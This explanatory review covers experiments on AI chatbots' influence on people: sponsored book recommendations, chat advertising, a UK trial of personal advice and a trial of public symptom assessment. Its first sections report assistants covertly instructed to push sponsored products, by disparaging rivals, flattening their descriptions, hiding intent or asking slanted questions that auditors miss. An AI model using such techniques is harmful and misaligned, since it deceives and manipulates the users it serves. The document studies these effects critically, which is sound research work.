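If a shopper asks for a novel about the Second World War and mentions enjoying spy stories, the assistant might call the sponsored book a gripping thriller, ideal for a fan of spy stories. It might call a second book well written but slow in the middle, and describe a third only as "a novel set in wartime France". In the chat persuasion condition, assistants used emotional language or superlatives 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and linked them to the shopper's tastes 65 points more often. They attached caveats to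 the unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often. Provably false praise was rare, at 3 points.

The researchers then estimated how each technique was related to what people chose. Moving from equal treatment of all books to completely one-sided use of a technique went with these increases in the chance of a sponsored choice:

- caveats about the other books: 20.9 points
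- flat descriptions of the other books: 18.9 points
- personalisation of the sponsored book: 11.8 points

The other eight techniques had no clear association. This result means little for superlatives, because the assistant used them for almost every sponsored book, leaving hardly any conversations without them for comparison.

The two strongest associations both involve making the alternatives look worse. That would be hard for a shopper to spot, because a dull description of a rival book doesn't look like advertising.

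These are associations, so the techniques may not have caused the choices. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but the assistant decided which techniques to use in each conversation. Suppose a shopper wants a funny memoir about cooking, and the only one in the catalogue is the sponsored book. The assistant can truthfully warn that the other four books are not about cooking, but the shopper would have picked the memoir anyway. This conversation would make caveats look effective even though they changed nothing. An experiment that told assistants to use one technique at a time would test whether each technique affects what shoppers choose.

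The concealed condition offers some further evidence. Its instructions asked for descriptions of similar length, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. The gap in personalisation fell from 65 to 33, and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38. Multiplying each fall by the association above gives a rough idea of its contribution:

flat descriptions: 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 points

personalisation: 0.32 × 11.8 = 3.8 points

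caveats: 0.17 × 20.9 = 3.6 points

Together, the eleven techniques account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points by which concealment reduced the sponsored-choice rate in the researchers' model. So treating the books more evenly probably weakened the persuasion. But the instructions changed several techniques at once, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

### How many shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, counting anyone who said no as zero.

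| Condition | Noticed bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people who failed to detect the persuasion had noticed nothing. Those who noticed something usually named the promoted books correctly, except in the placement conditions, where many were probably guessing.

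Assistants that hid their intentions were harder to catch, but they led to a third fewer sponsored choices than those that pushed openly. They still did 13.8 points better than simply placing the sponsored book first.

Each shopper saw only one version of the assistant and so had no unbiased description for comparison. Almost all the people Shi and colleagues interviewed, who did have such a description, recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative.

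### Whether labels fail

The sponsored-choice rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and the labels, at 55.5% compared with 61.2% without them. The researchers had predicted a fall, but this one wasn't statistically significant. That result doesn't establish that labels are ineffective.

Labels may still have an effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they were likely to miss a smaller one. If labels lower the rate by 5.7 points, an experiment this size would produce a significant fall only about one time in seven, given the researchers' strict correction for making ten comparisons.

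Labels left much of the persuasion in place. The assistant with labels still beat chat placement by 28.6 points (interval 19.5 to 37.8). On the central estimate, the warning and labels removed about a sixth of the effect of persuasion, and even a fall of 15.2 points would have removed less than half of it. A regulator could reasonably require labels but, like the researchers, expect them to be too weak on their own.

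One reason may be that the assistant praised and disparaged books about as much with the labels as without them, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels also marked only the sponsored books, although the strongest associations were with how the assistant described the other books. A warning such as "This assistant may play down competing products" might work better because shoppers would know what to look for. The experiment didn't test a warning like that, and it didn't test its own warning separately from the labels.

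The 35.1% detection accuracy is surprisingly low for people who had a label in front of them, but it may understate how many noticed the label. The question was about bias, and someone could read every label and still consider the recommendations fair because the assistant had been open about them. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the labels without using them to judge the advice. Asking people which books were sponsored would have shown how many overlooked the labels.

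### A book or a dollar

Participants could keep their chosen book or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book across conditions, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would presumably have taken the dollar.

But in every condition most people preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. So most participants didn't care much about having the book, and probably cared even less about which of five well-rated books they had picked. If so, the shares of people who kept their books would be equal whether or not the assistant had convinced anyone. People are also easy to steer when they are nearly indifferent, so the same assistant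 might have much less success with someone choosing a laptop or a mortgage.

The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat placement, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in search placement. In the chat persuasion condition, only about 152 of the 404 people had kept their book at first. Of those, 26 now took the dollar, or about one in six, while five people switched the other way.

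The researchers attribute the fall to reactance. It could also be a sensible correction, because a shopper who learns that an assistant was instructed to praise a book has less reason to expect the book to be good. The fall occurred despite the labels, so people must have learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the labels.

After collecting the data, the researchers discovered that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. This can't have affected the choices, because everyone expected real books at the time.

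Choosing the sponsored books at random gave the experiment a clean baseline, but it makes the results harder to apply to real advertising. Companies try to show products to people likely to want them, which should make persuasion easier and might also do shoppers less harm. But the books in the experiment were free, and an assistant promoting a more expensive book to real shoppers would have to overcome its price. The experiment also covered only one session of about eleven minutes with one type of product. Regular customers might come to trust an assistant more, or learn to take its praise less seriously.

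Hidden aims can also influence people on more personal questions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as steering them towards spending. Harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale. The study can't show whether people would also buy more, because it didn't measure purchases and only one of the five types of aim was commercial.

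### An earlier experiment with two novels

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, tested GPT-4 as a shopping assistant with 528 people in the United Kingdom. Participants spent up to ten minutes asking it about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which they would want to buy. The assistant had secret instructions to favour one of the novels without lying.

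When the assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of people chose that book, compared with 34% when it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers conclude that about 36% of people would switch books if the assistant favoured the other one.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the results from the larger catalogue, because it combines the effects of pushing in both directions and there was no neutral assistant. If 52% of users, the midpoint of the two results, would have chosen *Norwegian Wood* with a neutral assistant, excess uptake was about 38% for that book and 35% for the other. Both are below the 47% for chat persuasion but well above the 19% for concealed persuasion.

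About 61% of people noticed the steering, far more than among the American shoppers, but they had several advantages. The instructions had told them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, they had only two books to compare, and they could win £2 for correctly saying whether it was steering them and towards which book.

People who noticed the steering were still influenced by it. Among them, the share choosing *Norwegian Wood* was 30 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured that book than when it favoured the other one. Among those who didn't notice, the difference was 45 points. This fits the finding on labels, that knowing about the seller's interest removes only part of its influence. But the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, because people who notice steering may differ in other ways, such as being more sceptical or having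 a firmer initial preference.

### Steering by what the assistant asks

An assistant can also favour a product by choosing what to ask before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Each had to choose between two products and had fixed preferences that the assistant couldn't see. One model asked the shopper a question, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate recommender, which didn't know which product was sponsored, then used the answer to pick a product.

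A shopper might be choosing between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. The sponsored pair is much more comfortable, and the other sounds much better. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" Someone who cares most about sound, a little about comfort and hardly at all about battery life will truthfully answer "comfort" and get the sponsored pair. Someone who cares most about comfort will give the same answer and get the same pair. The two conversations are identical, but the sponsored pair is the better choice only for the second shopper.

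Li compared three sets of instructions in 40 cases. When the questioner was given a neutral instruction to ask about a useful difference, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. The figure was also 40% when the questioner was told that the platform benefited from one product but that the questions should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out the rival's. These targeted questions led to a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none.

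The null result for the mild instruction matters as much as the rise to 70%, because it gives no sign that a model will start asking slanted questions just because it knows that someone profits. The experiment shows only that slanted questions can work when a developer asks for them, in a simple setting where all the products followed the same pattern. Human shoppers might volunteer that they want good sound, or ask about it, but some would not, particularly if they didn't know that the headphones differed in sound quality.

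This method would be hard to detect in transcripts. A model that checked 20 of the targeted conversations found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer every time, although five of the shoppers had ended up clearly worse off. When asked whether the question covered the important differences between the products, the same model noticed the missing topic in all 20. An auditor therefore needs to compare the question with the products, not just check whether the recommendation follows from the answer. Li also found that asking a second, neutral question when the first left too much uncertainty removed nearly all of the harm.

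The shopper's answer, like the answer to any clarifying question, would be an entailed turn under Karnam and colleagues' labels. People also have little reason to resist a question that appears to help them choose.

### Advertising in chat products

Advertising in chat products has grown quickly since OpenAI began testing it in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and advertising was available in 89 countries. Only the Free and Go plans carry ads, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

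OpenAI says its advertisements carry clear labels, remain separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports. If so, they most resemble chat placement among the five experimental conditions, in which the assistant didn't argue for the sponsored book and the rate was only 6.8 points above chance. The 61.2% for chat persuasion is a reason to worry about what a company could build, but it doesn't estimate the effect of ChatGPT's current advertisements.

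Other formats may come closer to persuasion. Geo.tv also reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. An agent that openly represents a shop could resemble the condition with labels, where 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. Much would depend on whether the business can tell the agent how to describe competing products.

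Google is also putting more advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 28 October Google announced an expansion to ten more countries and, in the United States, advertisements after follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) says Google has promised to label the advertisements clearly. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reports that American advertisers can't opt out of these placements and that Google doesn't report results for each turn. Advertisers therefore can't tell from Google's reports whether people respond differently later in a conversation.

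Google has also started testing advertisements in AI Mode for people who connect their personal apps to it, a group that previously saw none. According to a help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, summaries and inferences from connected apps may shape the advertisements, although Google says it won't base them directly on a person's Gmail inbox or photos. In the book experiment, by contrast, sponsorship was random. A well-chosen advertisement may be both more useful and more persuasive, so a high response rate wouldn't show which explained its success.

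The companies can measure these effects better than outsiders can. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI is piloting "geo-based incrementality tests" with analytics firms. These tests compare sales in areas with and without an advertisement, which provides the baseline that conversation records lack. They measure how many extra sales the advertiser gained, but not whether the buyers would have been happier with a different product. Researchers could check whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers by asking it the same shopping questions in both kinds of area and comparing how it describes the advertised product and its rivals.

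## A British trial of personal advice from a chatbot

People also ask chatbots for advice about their sleep, jobs and marriages. They can take weeks to act on it, and the chat doesn't show whether they did. In the donated ChatGPT histories, suggestions failed most often when ChatGPT acted as an advisor, but those labels covered only the user's next message. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do afterwards. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and answered questions again two to three weeks later. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

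Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. That figure is much less striking given that 59.5% of a control group, who had only talked about their hobbies, said the same.

### Eight versions of one adviser

The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample through Prolific in July 2025. Each participant chose one of three topics (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as "Do you often have difficulty sleeping?", which helped them settle on a problem. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed their problem with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

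The eight groups form a 2 × 2 × 2 design, which means three factors with two settings each, in every possible combination:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | A long list of rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring users to experts |
| Actionability | Behave like a good friend and offer any advice that could help | Behave like a counsellor or physician and offer specific steps, such as building a habit |
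| Personal information | Only the problem the user wanted to discuss | Also the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers |

With the first setting of every factor, someone who sleeps badly might get advice from GPT-4o to relax more in the evenings. With the actionable prompt, the advice might be to give up coffee after lunch. If GPT-4o also had the person's questionnaire answers, and these showed that they often feel anxious, the advice could be to write down their worries before bed.

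Each group had only about 250 people, but the test of each factor uses every group. To test personal information, the researchers compare the four groups in which GPT-4o had it with the four in which it didn't. Each side then has about 1,000 people and the same mix of the other two factors. The design can also show whether one factor's effect depends on another, for example whether personal information matters only when the advice is specific.

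In the ninth group, the control, people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The model had no instructions to give advice but often gave it. About 95% of all participants came back for the follow-up, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

### Advice on problems and advice on hobbies

The two groups differ by 16.1 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues call this a 27% increase, because 75.6 is 27% more than 59.5. With the control rate as the baseline,

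excess uptake = (0.756 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 40%

The researchers' interval for the difference runs from 10 to 22 points, so excess uptake could be anywhere from about 25% to 54%.

GPT-4o's counselling can't account for the whole 75.6%, because well over half of the control group also said they had followed advice after a casual chat about a hobby. Some of them probably enjoy trying things out, and others may not have wanted to disappoint the researchers. The advice groups must include both kinds of people too.

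But the control rate isn't a true baseline, which for the bad sleeper would be the chance that they would have given up afternoon coffee without any advice. The control group instead reported whether they had followed other advice, such as trying the camera settings that GPT-4o recommended. Camera settings are easy and fun to try, which should raise uptake, but people also have less reason to bother. The 40% therefore compares two kinds of advice, and the effect of the personal advice could be larger or smaller. Excess uptake would be 65% if 30% of people would have done the recommended thing anyway, but only 19% if 70% would have.

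The groups also received different amounts of advice. GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per message in the hobby conversations and about 0.5 more in the conversations about problems. Suppose that a hobby conversation contains three suggestions and people have a 26% chance of following each one, independently of the others. Then 59.5% will follow at least one. With five suggestions, 78% will, even though people are no more willing to follow each one. The extra advice could therefore explain the whole difference, at least if people say yes after following a single suggestion.

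The researchers chose hobbies as the control topic to find out whether talking about a problem affects well-being differently from any pleasant conversation, and the topic suits that purpose better. They could have measured a true baseline with little extra work, because control participants had also picked health, careers or relationships and answered the 16 questions before the random assignment. At the follow-up, the researchers could have asked both groups whether they had done the things GPT-4o most often recommends for such problems. Or GPT-4o could have given each bad sleeper one of two equally suitable tips, chosen at random, and the follow-up could have asked everyone about both.

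### Personal information

Personal information was the only randomised factor with a clear effect, raising the share of people who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Both groups discussed the same kinds of problem, so this comparison is much less confounded than the one with the hobbies group. The excess uptake is about 16%.

The evidence for this effect is weak, though. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 points, and the researchers tested seven effects: the three factors, their three pairings and all three together. If all seven effects were actually zero, there would be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95^7) that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero.

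If the effect is real, Luettgau and colleagues think it was probably because the advice fitted people's circumstances better. GPT-4o did not give more advice when it had personal information, so the amount of advice can't explain the effect. They also suggest that the effect could be larger in everyday use, where a chatbot may draw on hundreds of past conversations.

The other two factors made no clear difference, but people may still care how specific their advice is. The actionable prompt made GPT-4o's messages about 42 words longer but barely changed how often it gave advice. Even when prompted to behave like a good friend, GPT-4o may have offered plenty of specific steps.

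*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalisation, had a less encouraging result. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The survey group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey that the person had filled in, the memory group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and the control group's had neither. After each session, participants rated how willing they were to act on that day's advice, on a seven-point scale. On the first day, the survey group was 0.39 points less willing than the control group, and the memory group 0.34 points less.

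The researchers suggest that this was reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know you before you have got acquainted may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to use, and people were almost as unwilling to take its advice. Both groups' chatbots had long instructions on how to personalise their answers, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the difference. The wording of the instructions could have put people off even when the chatbot knew nothing about them.

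Willingness rose in all three groups over the five days, fastest in the survey group. By the last day, that group's gap had halved to about 0.19 points, according to the published estimates. The memory group did not clearly catch up.

Participants in the British trial reported what they had done, while those in the DeepMind study said what they would do, so the results could both be right. Still, the DeepMind results cast doubt on the assumption that more personal data always makes advice more persuasive. The DeepMind study also tested behaviour. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and were paid for each valid one. They could consult an assistant that made some impossible suggestions. The personalised groups accepted no more of these than the control group. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions per person, though this result was exploratory.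 If it is confirmed, an assistant's memory of past conversations may make people more willing to accept its help without making them less critical of it.

### Serious problems and risky advice

Luettgau and colleagues measured how severe the problems were by combining participants' own ratings with ratings that GPT-4o made from the transcripts. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and less likely to follow it on mild or very severe ones. Even at the highest level of severity, 62% said they had followed the advice.

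People may not bother to act on a minor annoyance, and a 20-minute chat may not produce much of use to someone who has just lost their job. But severity wasn't randomised, and people with severe problems probably differ from others in many ways, including how much energy they have to try things.

The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. They found no clear relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and concluded that users don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences.

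That conclusion is too strong. The best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, and the interval only just included zero. At the low end of the interval, one extra point on the stakes scale would reduce a rate of 76% to about 72%.

Most of the advice was also probably mild. The researchers say that participants mainly raised relatively low-stakes issues, and the severity of a problem correlated only weakly with the stakes of the advice (0.18), so people with serious problems often got modest suggestions. Someone whose marriage is in trouble might be told to pick a quiet evening to talk, which isn't reckless to try. The trial therefore gives little indication of how many people would leave their spouse because GPT-4o recommended it.

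People who discussed health followed the advice more often (73.0%) than those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). One possible reason is that changing jobs usually takes more than three weeks, while a person can start going for walks the next day. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of participants.

### Who followed the advice

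Several other things were associated with following the advice, but none of them was randomised.

People's stated intention to follow the advice was the strongest predictor of whether they later reported following it. Each extra point on the intention scale nearly doubled the odds. This gives some support to studies that measure only intentions, like the one about ordering pizza. But both measures were self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice to appear consistent with their earlier answer.

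People also followed advice more often when it had surprised them. This slightly supports the view that GPT-4o changed what people did, because they are less likely to have already planned to do something that surprised them. But people may also remember surprising advice better when asked about it weeks later.

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, had no clear association overall. When the researchers split it into five parts, they found associations for two of them, flattery and answers designed to win the user's approval. This analysis was exploratory, and the user's own attitude could easily explain the associations. Someone already enthusiastic about getting fit gives the model more to praise and is also more likely to go running.

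Religious people, younger people and people with more experience of chatbots were more likely to say they had followed the advice. The odds were about 1.6 times as high for religious people, roughly the difference between 70% and 79%. Gender and education made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some groups may be more exposed to bad advice, but add that these people may bring problems that are easier to solve.

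Users' engagement with the model had no clear association with whether they later followed its advice. The researchers measured engagement with one score that combined the number of messages, questions and objections from each user. Because the score mixes curiosity with disagreement, it can't show whether people who object during a conversation are more likely to resist the advice afterwards.

### Well-being

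Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater well-being. This was just as true of hobby advice, so those people may already have been ready to make changes or may tend to give positive answers. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety.

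Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether a conversation with a chatbot is better than none. But the advice groups were doing no better than the hobby group after two or three weeks, which suggests the advice didn't greatly help the people who took it.

### Taking people's word for it

The trial's main weakness is that nobody checked whether people did what they said they had done. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that made them look good. A person who went to bed early once and a person who changed their whole routine could also both truthfully say they had followed the advice.

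False claims affect the headline figure more than the comparison between groups. Suppose that everyone who followed the advice says so, and that a share s of the others say so too. Then

reported rate = true rate + s × (1 − true rate)

The share of people who admit they didn't follow the advice is therefore the true share multiplied by (1 − s). If s is the same in both groups, (1 − s) cancels out of the excess uptake calculation. For example, if 40% of the people who didn't follow the advice say they did, the true rates are 59.3% for personal advice and 32.5% for hobby advice, far below the reported rates, but excess uptake is still 40%.

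The comparison fails if one group is more reluctant to admit they did nothing, which is probably the case, since doing nothing about your drinking is more embarrassing than doing nothing about your photography. If the hobby group answered honestly and 40% of the people who ignored personal advice claimed to have followed it, the true rate of following advice would be 59.5% in both groups, and false answers would account for the whole difference.

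This problem is less likely to affect the personalisation result, since both groups discussed similarly sensitive topics. But people who had a friendlier or more attentive conversation might still feel more obliged to say it had helped.

It would be easy to check whether people followed some kinds of advice. Researchers could use step counts for people who were told to walk more, or ask to see the email that a participant said they had sent to their manager. Checking even a tenth of the answers would give an estimate of s in each group. In the experiments with books and donations, researchers directly recorded what people decided, but those decisions were much less important to people than their health or relationships.

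### The advice that participants never saw

To protect participants, the researchers used a second model to check every message before it appeared. They had trained it on about 6,300 invented examples of advice, graded by professionals such as clinicians and career coaches. If the second model flagged a message as harmful, GPT-4o wrote another.

The researchers later read the blocked messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The filter can't explain why so many people followed the advice, because even if all 22 were in the advice groups and the filter changed what each of them did, the overall rate would have moved by only about one percentage point.

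The trial provides limited evidence about safety because the figure of 0.09% covers only harmful messages that the filter caught. In tests, the filter distinguished clearly safe from clearly harmful advice 96% of the time, but those tests excluded borderline cases. The professionals often disagreed about how harmful an example was. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health. Some of the advice that participants saw might therefore have worried another expert.

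The long list of safety rules made no detectable difference to how often GPT-4o produced harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting does little for safety, but the trial produced so few harmful messages that it could have detected only a very large effect.

The filter also removed the cases that would have been most informative about resistance. For example, the trial doesn't show whether people would have stopped taking prescribed medication if GPT-4o had told them to, or recognised that the advice was bad. Its participants were also not patients. Tests in which people judge medical symptoms with a chatbot's help are closer to that situation, although the symptoms are imaginary.

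### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Luettgau and colleagues find their results surprising because earlier research suggested that people resist advice from machines. They cite *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which participants chose whether a human forecaster's or a statistical algorithm's predictions would determine their payment. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. This was because people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

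Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that many papers cite the earlier paper as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake. The two findings are compatible, because people may trust an algorithm at first and then give up on it too readily when it fails.

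The British trial found no evidence of algorithm aversion, but it was very unlikely to find any. Participants never chose between GPT-4o and a person, and they had no score to show whether a suggestion about sleep, for example, was right. Most people probably saw no obvious mistakes in a single 20-minute conversation, and the filter removed some of the worst ones. The kind of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described would be more likely to appear after people had tried the advice and it had failed.

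The trial isn't evidence of algorithm appreciation either, because it had no comparison group who received the same advice from a human counsellor, or believed they had. The 75.6% who followed the chatbot's advice would look like mild aversion if 85% of that group had followed it, but like appreciation if 60% had.

In the trial, experienced chatbot users were more likely than beginners to follow the advice, though they had presumably seen more mistakes. But this comparison may understate aversion, because people put off by the mistakes would have stopped using chatbots and so would not count as experienced.

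People may also be less averse to chatbots than to forecasting algorithms because they can always modify a chatbot's advice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If the bad sleeper can't face giving up coffee, they can ask the chatbot for something easier, or drink one cup instead of three and still feel that they followed the advice.

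People may also follow advice for reasons that have little to do with who gives it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people were no more likely to follow moral advice when it came with reasons. This held whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or to a moral advisor. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. However, Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if its justification was bad. People may not need a reason to follow advice, but they may still notice when they are given a bad one.

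A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's advice was good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' answers above the most popular Reddit replies to people seeking advice, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The experts also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on nearly every measure, so a newer model won't necessarily give advice that people are more willing to follow.

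## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

Someone who ignores a chatbot's correct suggestion that their headache may be a bleed around the brain could die. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults judged the symptoms of imaginary patients. When participants used a chatbot, it mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of their final answers included one.

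### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors helped write ten scenarios about conditions including the common cold, pneumonia, gallstones and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. Each describes the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and includes irrelevant details, so participants have to work out what matters. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night.

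For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. Naming any condition on the combined list counted as correct.

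The scoring is strict for actions and lenient for conditions. Someone who chose A&E when the doctors had chosen an ambulance got no credit. For conditions, the paper's illustration of the headache case lists cluster headache, which is very painful but not life-threatening, alongside haemorrhage and meningitis, so a participant could name a "relevant" condition without recognising the danger.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers, with no more than two from any person. The researchers collected the answers between August and October 2024, so the models are now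 at least two years old.

### Where the correct suggestions disappeared

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, without a participant in between. These are the shares of cases with at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Model's answer to the full scenario | Mentioned in conversation | Participants' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | At most 34.5% |
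| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | At most 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | At most 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points disappeared between the scenario and the conversation, and at least another 31 between the conversation and the final answer. The second loss concerns suggestions that were available to the participant. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had got it from GPT-4o,

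share of conversations with a relevant suggestion that led to a relevant answer = 34.5 / 65.7 = 53%

At least 47% of the participants to whom GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition finished without naming any. The figure is higher if some people thought of a relevant condition that GPT-4o hadn't mentioned. Differences in wording can't explain many of these failures, because the scoring software missed only two correct answers in a hand-checked sample of 200.

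Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Even when a chatbot mentions a relevant condition, its users may not name it.

One difficulty for participants was choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

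The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If the three chatbot groups had a combined rate of 33%, which is consistent with the published limit, the control group's rate was about 46%. Using that as the baseline,

excess uptake = (0.33 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = −24%

A negative result means that some people who failed to name a relevant condition with a chatbot would have named one using their usual sources. One possible explanation, which the trial didn't test, is that a web page about meningitis lists the other symptoms to check for, while a chatbot's short answer may give only the name.

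The chatbots made no significant difference to the choice of action, which participants got right about 43% of the time. In a short summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". That is a fair reading of the results on naming conditions, at least for these models, but it is too strong for the choice of action.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

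*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reproduces two participants' exchanges with GPT-4o about a student's headache. The first participant mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, but left out that the headache had started suddenly.

GPT-4o named two possibilities, migraine and tension headache. For both, it recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and painkillers, and a visit to a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, so it hardly mattered which one the participant accepted. It did not mention the haemorrhage, so the participant had no correct suggestion to accept or refuse.

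The second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o again named two possibilities, this time meningitis and a brain haemorrhage, and advised going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance.

This pair doesn't prove that the word "suddenly" caused the whole difference between the answers, because the messages also differed in other ways and a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions. The missing detail wasn't entirely to blame either. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, points out that the first participant had mentioned a stiff neck, which is also a sign of something very serious.

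GPT-4o could also have asked whether the headache had started suddenly. Lumley, a biostatistician, argues that learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training, and sees no reason in principle why models couldn't learn it too. The user's answer to the headache question would have counted as an entailed turn, but in this case a higher acceptance rate would have meant a more useful chatbot.

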